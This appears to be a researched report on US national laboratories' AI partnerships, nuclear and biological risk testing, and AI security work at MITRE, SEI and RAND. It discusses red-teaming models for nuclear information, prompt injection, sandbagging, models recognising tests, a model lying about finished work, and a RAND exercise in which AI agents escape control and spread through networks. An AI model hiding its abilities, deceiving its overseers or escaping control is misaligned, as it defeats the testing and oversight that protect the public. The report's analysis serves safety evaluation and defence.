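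On December 18, 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as chipmakers and cloud companies. Each signatory had either replied to a public request for information or already had a related project with DOE or its laboratories, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). FedScoop reported that many of the companies attended meetings at the White House or in Congress that day. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called the memoranda "24 new research partnerships."

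A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do together. It does not usually oblige anyone to spend money or deliver a product, although the parties can make particular clauses binding, such as those on confidentiality. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information and a path to discussing "potential follow-on agreements." OpenAI therefore agreed to exchange expertise and discuss projects, for example on fusion energy. A later contract or cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) would have to settle which models the laboratories receive, who owns the results and what the scientists may publish.

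Anthropic described its agreement as a multi-year partnership that could affect all 17 laboratories, but it stated its plans conditionally. The company "seeks to provide" researchers with Claude and a team of engineers, who could build AI agents for DOE's priorities and software connecting Claude to scientific instruments. It also "aspires to expand" its existing arrangements and refers to "potential future arrangements." The finished work it cites, the deployment at Livermore and the nuclear risk classifier it developed with NNSA, came before the agreement.

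The table compares what the parties announced under each agreement.

| Agreement | Science | Weapons work | Security testing | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the weapons laboratories, January 2025 | Basic science, medicine, energy, physics | Nuclear security; classified research on Venado | Earlier bioweapon risk work with Los Alamos; more expected on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | None, apart from "consultations on AI safety" |
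| AI Jam, February 2025 | Scientists' own research problems | National security in general terms | A general reference to testing for risks | None |
| Claude at Livermore, July 2025 | Fusion, materials, biology, computing | Nuclear deterrence | None; Claude would help detect biological threats | None |
| DOE's announcement of 24 memoranda, December 2025 | Discovery science and energy | National security; a separate request for ideas on AI in this field | None | None |
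| OpenAI memorandum, December 2025 | AI and advanced computing, including for fusion | Recalls the deployment on Venado | Recalls biology evaluations with Los Alamos | None; general interest in using AI safely in research |
| Anthropic memorandum, December 2025 | Energy, life sciences, research productivity | None | Recalls the nuclear classifier | None |

The empty last column suggests that nobody regarded alignment research as a main purpose of these deals, but it is not evidence that the laboratories refused to do it. The companies wanted scientific customers and government support, DOE wanted faster research, and press releases usually give little technical detail. DOE's own account of its work on AI risk, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, updated in May 2026), has a similar emphasis. It lists adversarial testing against weapons and grid threats, testbeds for new AI tools, privacy technology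 and assessments of models' scientific abilities. Some Genesis money has also gone to research on AI reliability, which is closer to alignment.

### Genesis in 2026

By July 2026 Genesis had started funding projects. Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 of them, on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, 2026). The Department of Energy (2026) also announced more than $800 million in commitments from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which outside organizations take part in the mission. The consortium then included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies.

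In November the program's director, Darío Gil, said about 70 organizations were participating. Industry had committed $2.5 billion to Genesis as a whole, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). That total may cover more than the consortium figure from July, so contributions may not have tripled in four months. Much of the $2.5 billion is computing, access to models, and tokens, the units of text by which companies measure use. A laboratory can use donated tokens to run experiments on a model's answers, including some alignment experiments, but not to look inside the model.

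Public money has been harder to obtain. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three DOE offices. The laboratories are operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary measure that expires on December 11. "We are limited by funding," Gil told FedScoop. A shortage of money makes contributions from AI companies more important to the program, which will probably favor projects that produce visible scientific results.

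### Theft and espionage

Wentz wrote the CSIS analysis before the Genesis order, when the administration was proposing an "American Science Cloud" to share laboratory data with universities and companies. Wentz's main worry is that the partnerships put two valuable targets in the same place. Classified weapons systems are on closed networks, but the laboratories also have less restricted systems for preparing data, training models and working with partners. A foreign hacker who broke into one of those systems to steal a company's model might also find information related to nuclear weapons.

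American officials might then mistake commercial theft for an attempt to scout nuclear systems, and retaliate more strongly than they would for an attack on an ordinary company. According to CSIS, the threat of a stronger response may deter some attackers, but an attack that does happen is more likely to escalate.

Attackers could also target the laboratories' partners instead, and each new partner adds another possible way in. Wentz gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, which has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. The analysis recommends designating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, renewing a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and checking the identity of everyone who joins the science cloud. The most sensitive data would stay inside the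 laboratories.

Wentz does not cite a case of theft resulting from a laboratory's AI partnership, so this is an argument about incentives and weak points. It applies more strongly to Genesis, which has dozens of outside participants, than to Venado. OpenAI delivered o3 by hand to a closed network, which makes theft over the internet very difficult, although an insider could still try to copy the weights. Wentz also sees advantages for defense, such as using AI to find faults in nuclear weapons or detect network intrusions.

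The arrangement that best protects the weights is also the least convenient for outside researchers. A university scientist could work with data on a shared cloud after an identity check, but running an experiment on Venado would require a clearance and a reason to be there. If alignment research requires access to the weights of the most advanced models, good security would move more of it to places like Los Alamos.

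### The laboratories and the Anthropic dispute

In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon put the laboratories' use of Claude in doubt. The Pentagon wanted access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk." Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that this label is more typically given to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

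DOE had no part in the original argument but had to follow the president's order. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. The review presumably included the nuclear classifier, which Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* had described as a model for other developers.

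Hegseth had also forbidden anyone doing business with the military to have commercial dealings with Anthropic. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported that defense contractors and federally funded laboratories could not tell whether using Claude would endanger their government work. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on March 5, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

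At least some laboratories kept using Claude. A court suspended the phase-out with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. In July, Idaho, Livermore and Pacific Northwest national laboratories were piloting Claude for coding, according to the DOE inventory cited in FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*. DOE's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said the department had more time because it had first bought Claude in 2024, and "everybody wants it." The inventory does not show how many of Livermore's 10,000 employees were still using the laboratory-wide product.

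The courts then reached different results on two versions of the supply-chain label, which the Pentagon had issued under separate laws:

| Date (2026) | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 27 | A federal district judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic | Struck down one designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company |
| September 25 | The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, with one judge dissenting | Upheld the other designation, under a law on federal purchasing |

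Lin called the government's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). One reason to doubt the security concerns was that the government itself was using Anthropic's Mythos model. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly among the users (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). After the appeals court found "ample support" for the remaining designation, Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

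The surviving label does not clearly require DOE to give up Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in early September that it applied to the Defense Department and its industrial base. But the weapons laboratories also do paid work for the Defense Department, so they may have to keep Claude out of those projects even if other scientists in the same building can use it.

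DOE has responded by adding suppliers. Its internal AI service already offers Google's Gemini as well as Claude, and in July the department was working on adding OpenAI's models. Ordinary users can switch if one model becomes unavailable. Switching is less helpful to a team studying the behavior of a particular model, because its results may not apply to another company's system. Such a team would need guaranteed access for the length of the study, and the public terms of the 2025 agreements do not provide that.

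## How do the laboratories test models for nuclear and biological dangers?

The security tests that OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned in their 2025 agreements came from two projects that became public in 2024. In one, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude models. In the other, biologists at Los Alamos set out to measure how much an OpenAI model could help a beginner with laboratory work. The nuclear test results are secret, although the tests led to a classifier that scans conversations for signs of weapons development. The biology results are public, but they come from a very small study.

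### Why nuclear testers need clearances

Only someone who knows how nuclear weapons are designed can reliably grade a model's answer on the subject, and much of that knowledge is secret. The questions can be secret too, because a foreign government could learn which steps in building a weapon are hardest by seeing a set of questions about them.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report for the company's first full reasoning model, shows the limits of testing without classified information. OpenAI recruited nine nuclear and radiological experts, who used no classified information. After training and a 20-question quiz on the company's risk levels, they questioned a version of o1 that had not learned to refuse dangerous requests. They rated 32 of 42 conversations as low risk and 10 as medium. Four had first been rated high, but other experts lowered those ratings. OpenAI concluded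 that the released model could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. But the company also said that it could not assess certain steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with DOE.

The answers may count as Restricted Data as soon as the model produces them, and the same legal problem could extend to the model itself. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, suggests that a model might be secret if nothing can stop it from communicating nuclear secrets. If a filter works, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add such a filter, but filtering is extremely difficult once anyone can download the weights.

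OpenAI was able to use private specialists for its biology tests of o1. It used virology questions from the nonprofit SecureBio and hired experts from Signature Science, a national security contractor. Those experts tried 34 scenarios involving new chemical or biological threats and rated 22 as medium risk and 12 as low. A clearance would still matter if a test drew on intelligence about what a particular group was trying to make.

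### From threat model to report

Testers usually begin with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the system, what that person knows and what they can afford. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), the biologists at Los Alamos, argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from AI, is hard to define without a threat model. Uplift for a lone beginner might mean completing a procedure at all, while the amount produced might matter more for an attacker with a specific target.

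The next step is to design a task that stands in for the dangerous activity. Romero-Severson and colleagues list five requirements, in order of importance:

1. The task must be safe even if a beginner makes mistakes.
2. Few or no people should be able to complete it without AI, because otherwise there is no room to see an improvement.
3. It should resemble what the imagined attacker would do.
4. It should consist of separate parts, so that someone who fails one can still try the next.
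5. The score should depend on measurements, with as little as possible left to an observer's opinion.

Biologists can meet the first requirement by using harmless organisms. In the public accounts of nuclear tests, the experts only talk with the model.

The testers then need access to the model on a system approved for the secrets involved, because the questions and answers can't pass through a company's ordinary servers. Ideally they also get a version that does not refuse, like the one OpenAI's experts had. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but not what the model could have answered.

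Experts grade each answer on whether it is correct and whether it would help someone who could already search the internet. A second opinion is useful because experts disagree, as the four lowered ratings for o1 illustrate. The testers then report to the company, which is difficult when the tests are classified because the company's engineers may not be allowed to see the details that would best explain a problem. A cleared employee could read the full report, while the engineers might receive only a risk level or general advice on what to block.

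### Anthropic and the NNSA

NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, six months before a presidential memorandum called on DOE and other agencies to test AI in classified settings. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before. The company prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider. NNSA later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot program due to run until February 2025. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that the evaluations were continuing.

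Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, citing the work's sensitivity, but it planned to share findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. The public therefore does not know whether Claude ever gave an answer that would have helped a weapons program. NNSA later helped build a safeguard, perhaps because its staff saw something worrying, or perhaps as a precaution against future models.

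The arrangement solved the problem that OpenAI described in the o1 report. NNSA's experts could ask questions that a company's own testers would not know to ask, and could judge the answers. But it requires outsiders to trust both parties about the results.

### Warning signs without secrets

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive. This was possible because recognizing a suspicious question takes less knowledge than answering it. An indicator can describe a kind of question that a student or reactor engineer would rarely ask, without giving the answer or explaining why it matters. A very specific list could still reveal which steps officials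 consider important, so NNSA had to decide how much detail was safe.

Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts concerning conversations from benign ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. To test it, they needed examples whose correct labels they already knew. Because Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations and NNSA could not share secrets, they used synthetic prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples that NNSA supplied. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. They then refined the system and repeated the process.

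Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 21, 2025) reported that in preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

All the errors were missed harmful prompts. They made up 3.8 percent of all prompts and 5.2 percent of the harmful ones, so roughly 73 percent of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and only about 80 were harmless.

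Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of harmless conversations would still have a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. To show with the usual 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the testers would need about 3,000 harmless prompts and no errors. The scores may also overstate the classifier's accuracy if Anthropic reused prompts on which it had already corrected the classifier.

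Anthropic had deployed the classifier on part of Claude's traffic by the time of the announcement. Real conversations were less clear-cut than the synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some users who were only discussing current affairs. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, then identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately concerning, whereas a spy would probably try to sound like a student. The company did not publish a detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic.

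Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubts that the classifier protects anything. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a model is limited by its training data, so one trained without nuclear secrets cannot reveal them.

One reply is that people can work out secret information from public sources. Princeton CITP gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information, after which the government classified his work. A model that reasons well might do something similar without any secrets in its training data. But building a weapon takes much more than a design, and governments can also limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling the material needed to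 make them. The classifier may therefore reduce the danger only slightly. NNSA's red-teaming results would help settle the disagreement, but they are not public.

Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Another company could build a similar filter without repeating the year of red-teaming, but NNSA would still need to check the filter against that company's model.

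### An illustrative calculation of false alarms

Very few people who talk to an AI model are trying to build a weapon, so even an accurate classifier will produce mostly false alarms. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe Claude or any other real system.

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model, and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

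| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 10,095 flagged conversations, about 0.9 percent (95) would be harmful, so a reviewer would read roughly 106 to find one.

Catching all 100 harmful conversations would barely change this, because it would add only five real flags. Reducing false alarms helps much more. For half of the flags to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 100,000. Adding a second check is probably easier. If it dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and kept 95 percent of the real ones, about 100 false alarms and 90 real ones would remain. Anthropic uses its summarizing tool as a second check, although it has not published the tool's error rates.

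How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. A large company could have software or staff look at 10,000 conversations, but it could not reasonably suspend 10,000 accounts or report that many people to the police.

Automatic blocking can also hinder ordinary users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the model passed queries on some risky topics to a less capable one. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that these safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce such mistakes. The company still barred work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

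### The biology study at Los Alamos

Someone can know a biological procedure and still be unable to carry it out, because much of the skill is tacit, or learned through practice and hard to put into words. Earlier tests, such as RAND's, had mostly scored written plans. Los Alamos wanted to see what happened when beginners used real equipment.

In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to test experts and novices with GPT-4o, a model that could take voice and video as well as text. A participant who did not recognize a piece of equipment could show it to the camera. The tasks would be harmless stand-ins for more dangerous ones. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) added that earlier written tests had found a "mild uplift" from ChatGPT-4, and that the laboratory had set up a group to study the risks of AI.

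The pilot study that Romero-Severson and colleagues published in December 2025 was more modest, with ten participants, all Los Alamos employees who had no experience of laboratory biology. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1, and the other five to use only the internet. Each person worked separately for about three days and had to put a piece of DNA into ordinary laboratory bacteria, get the bacteria to produce proinsulin (which the body turns into insulin) and prepare a sample for testing. Participants could make two attempts, and an expert briefly helped those who were stuck.

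| Result | Internet only (5 people) | o1 and internet (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 | 3 |

The group with o1 did better on every measure, but by only one or two people. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in favor of the o1 group about 26 percent of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the study was too small to reach statistical significance and describe the results as consistent with uplift.

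The researchers identified another weakness in the design. Most people without AI could eventually complete the task, so there was little room for the model to improve on their results. Some of those people might have failed without the expert help, which makes this harder to interpret. The researchers suggest making the task harder in future studies, for example with a time limit or mislabeled samples.

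The study was more informative about how people use AI in a laboratory. In early trials with the voice and video version, volunteers found the system distracting and mostly used text instead. It also told them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down. Because instructions for specific equipment were a frequent point of failure, the researchers suggest that developers could make misuse harder by having models refuse to give them, though this might also inconvenience many students.

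Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like this should focus on describing in detail how AI helps, rather than on statistical significance. This makes sense for finding the points where a safeguard might work. But a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know roughly how large the effect is, and ten participants are too few to estimate that.

The project took 17 months from announcement to publication. By then o1 was a year old, and Los Alamos was running o3 on Venado. The researchers concede that nobody can repeat such an experiment for every new model. They propose a few large trials, possibly run by a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps. Testers could then build simulated problems around those points, with video and sound, and give the problems to each new model. OpenAI supplied the models and technical assistance for the pilot, and the laboratory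 paid for it partly from its laboratory-directed research and development funds.

### Larger studies in 2026

Other organizations carried out the larger studies that followed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomized trial of its kind, in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory over eight weeks. Access to AI did not significantly improve their chances of completing the whole series of tasks, which only about 5 percent did with or without it. People with AI did get further through some procedures, with an estimated improvement of roughly 1.4-fold on a typical task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

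AI made a much larger difference when the work was entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of them.

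Together, the two studies suggest that in 2025 practical skill was still a barrier for beginners. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, warn against relying on that barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and argue that models can put into words much of what such a project requires. A determined person who keeps trying for months may also behave differently from the trial participants, who were volunteers with eight weeks and no such motive.

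The models have improved since then as well. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but it was not certain. A null result from mid-2025 models is therefore little reassurance about those of late 2026.

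None of this biology work seems to have depended on a national laboratory. To test how well GPT-5 could improve a molecular biology procedure, OpenAI worked with a start-up, Red Queen Bio. In this field, the laboratories would add most when a test requires classified intelligence or facilities that private firms lack.

### What the tests reveal about a model's aims

Romero-Severson and colleagues write that a capability is "value neutral" and becomes risky only through a person's intentions and actions. This is a reasonable assumption for their experiment, in which the model answers questions and a human does the work. But it leaves out the possibility that a model might pursue a harmful aim of its own, which a test with this design would not detect. A model may answer a question about a dangerous procedure correctly because it is following instructions, or refuse because it has learned to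 refuse that kind of question. Its refusal is weak evidence of how it would behave when running a computer network. The nuclear classifier is even less relevant to a model's own aims, since it looks for signs of misuse in conversations.

Anthropic assesses misalignment and biological risks separately. In the September system card, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low", citing new uncertainty after recent incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. It based its biological judgment on what the model could do for a person.

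But the result of a security test can depend on a model's aims. A model that does badly on questions about weapons may lack the knowledge, as testers normally conclude, or it may be hiding an ability, as the secret model does in the invented power-grid example. Researchers call this kind of hiding sandbagging, and it means that a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

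Cleared experts could help detect a model that is hiding a dangerous skill, because they are among the few people who can distinguish between kinds of wrong answers. If a model solved the hard early parts of a nuclear problem but repeatedly made an elementary mistake at the crucial step, a weapons designer might notice that the pattern does not look like ignorance. To find out whether the model was hiding the skill, the team would need to retrain it or examine its internal workings. The public accounts of NNSA's work with Anthropic describe experts questioning Claude, but do not mention access to retrain it or examine its internal workings.

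## What do MITRE, RAND and the defense research centers do on AI safety?

MITRE, RAND and the Software Engineering Institute publish much more of their AI work than NNSA's nuclear testers can. MITRE catalogues attacks on AI systems, and the Software Engineering Institute handles reports of flaws in them. RAND studies how to stop people from stealing a model and what the government should do if one escapes human control. Most of this is security work or policy analysis. Private donations have paid for much of RAND's part of it, which led to a political dispute.

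### MITRE's catalogue of attacks

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a free public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, laid out like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. Each "tactic" is something an attacker wants to achieve, such as getting access to a model, and the "techniques" under it are ways to achieve it. ATLAS also lists defenses and describes real cases, such as ShadowRay, in which attackers broke into computers running Ray, a popular open-source tool for AI work.

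MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), which does joint research with companies, says ATLAS covers techniques from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security teams. A bank could use ATLAS as a checklist when testing a customer chatbot. One likely test is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the chatbot will read, for example to make it reveal account data.

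The ATLAS data that MITRE (2026) released in May contain 16 tactics and 101 techniques. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training company, counts 170 techniques, probably because it includes subtypes, along with 57 case studies and 35 defenses. Much of the recent growth came from the Secure AI project, whose contributors include Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the project added more than 45 techniques and subtypes, with special attention to AI agents. ATLAS now has monthly releases and a filter that separates established threats from emerging ones. The project team has written code that lets a company stage a prompt injection attack on its own chatbot.

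Companies are often reluctant to admit publicly that they were attacked. In October 2024, MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing, which accepts reports of attacks and accidents (MITRE, 2024). A company fills in an online form about the affected system, the attacker and how staff noticed the problem. The form uses STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats. MITRE then shares an anonymous version with trusted contributors (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2024). Companies have a reason to take part because those that submit an incident can see other companies' reports (IT Brew, 2024).

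One purpose of the reports is to expand ATLAS. If three banks reported the same new technique, for example, MITRE could describe it publicly without naming them. A weapons laboratory might similarly publish a general method and keep the test results secret. MITRE's approach has a similar weakness, because outsiders cannot tell how much of what the contributors know reaches the public catalogue.

The project page for the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Secure AI v1.0* lists "Funding Research Participants", so member companies seem to have paid for at least part of the work. It is therefore MITRE work, but not necessarily the work of one of its FFRDCs.

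ATLAS mostly deals with people attacking AI, but MITRE also studies how AI could help attackers. In *OCCULT* (2025), Michael Kouremetis and colleagues at MITRE tested language models on offensive cyber operations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered over 90 percent of one set of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. In 2024, MITRE opened an AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in Virginia. Assurance means gathering evidence that a system will work acceptably for its users, which can include checking for unwanted behavior as well as attacks.

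### The AI security incident response team

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University set up the first computer emergency response team in 1988. In 2023 it created a similar team for AI, the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). The team responds to threats and incidents and leads research on how to do so, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. It works with sponsors in the Defense and Homeland Security departments, according to Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*.

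A flaw in one AI model can affect dozens of products that use it, but people who find a flaw often tell only one company. SEI staff helped outside researchers build a reporting website, FLARE-AI, to deal with this. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the process:

1. Anyone can fill in a form about an AI flaw or incident, and the site turns it into a standard report that computers can read.
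2. The person chooses who should receive it, such as the developer, a government agency or SEI.
3. If it goes to SEI, AISIRT and the older response team review it and look for other products with the same weakness.
4. If necessary, they contact the affected companies and arrange for disclosure.
5. They can then publish a notice and give the flaw a number in the public list of software vulnerabilities.

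The public can read the notices, but usually only after the companies have had time to fix the problem. Work that AISIRT does privately for its government sponsors may never appear.

This process suits a fault that a company can repair, such as a setting that exposes customer data. FLARE-AI could also receive a report of an alignment problem, such as a model that lies about having finished its work, but the developer might not know the cause or have a reliable fix before publication.

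Federal guidance on such cases is at an early stage. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, planned one set of guidance on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides, lists ATLAS and Carnegie Mellon's work on documenting incidents among the existing resources.

### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024) asked what it would take to stop someone from stealing a frontier model. They focused on the weights because a thief who has them can run the model cheaply and ignore its developer's restrictions. They drew on published sources and interviews with 32 experts to list 38 methods of attack, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used most of these methods against other targets.

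The researchers then defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. With the experts' help, they scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. In general, a defense belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the method the defense is meant to stop. Eight methods were feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a company that prepares for criminals might overlook them.

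Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate, opportunistic efforts | Weights kept only on servers, better protection of encryption keys, outside security reviews |
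| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

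The hardware limit at SL4 works because weights are much larger than text. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the equipment lets out at most one megabyte per second. Copying the weights would take a million seconds, or almost 12 days, even if the thief used the whole connection. The experts disagreed sharply about whether the measure was worthwhile, with some expecting it to barely affect legitimate users and others expecting it to be ineffective and seriously harm normal service.

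They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, which could exclude many alignment researchers. Nevo and colleagues suggest that well-designed software could reduce the conflict between security and productivity. It might, for example, let a researcher run approved experiments on the weights without being able to copy them.

The experts disagreed on whether the goal was realistic at the highest levels. A few thought SL3 would stop anyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The report concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Cleared centers have some of the necessary experience. Los Alamos, for example, already keeps o3 on an isolated network, although isolation is only one of the SL5 requirements.

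Since 2024, others have started writing detailed plans for reaching the top level, SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adapts an existing NIST list of security controls to AI data centers. Its first version contains 43 controls, mostly for buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to arrange. The goal is to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Nevo has also proposed a national effort to reach SL5 in IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

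RAND has extended the scheme from model weights to the ideas behind them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that an employee can give away a valuable training technique in a short conversation. Their main answer is compartmentalization, so that few people know the whole of an important idea. The top two of their five levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Weapons scientists already accept many such rules, but alignment researchers are used to discussing their methods openly. If a technique for making models safer also made them more capable, these rules could slow its spread to other developers.

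### Loss of control and emergencies

RAND has also studied emergencies that an AI system itself, rather than a thief, might cause. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which abilities would make this possible or which warning signs are best, and no clear threshold in developers' safety policies for starting an emergency response. They recommend a shared definition, regular drills, whistleblower protections and containment plans that companies can carry out quickly. They also call on developers and outside researchers to prioritize alignment.

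*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how another RAND group simulated such an emergency. The group ran one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", four times with different participants. In each two-hour session, 10 to 16 people played senior officials on the National Security Council. They first had to respond to a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

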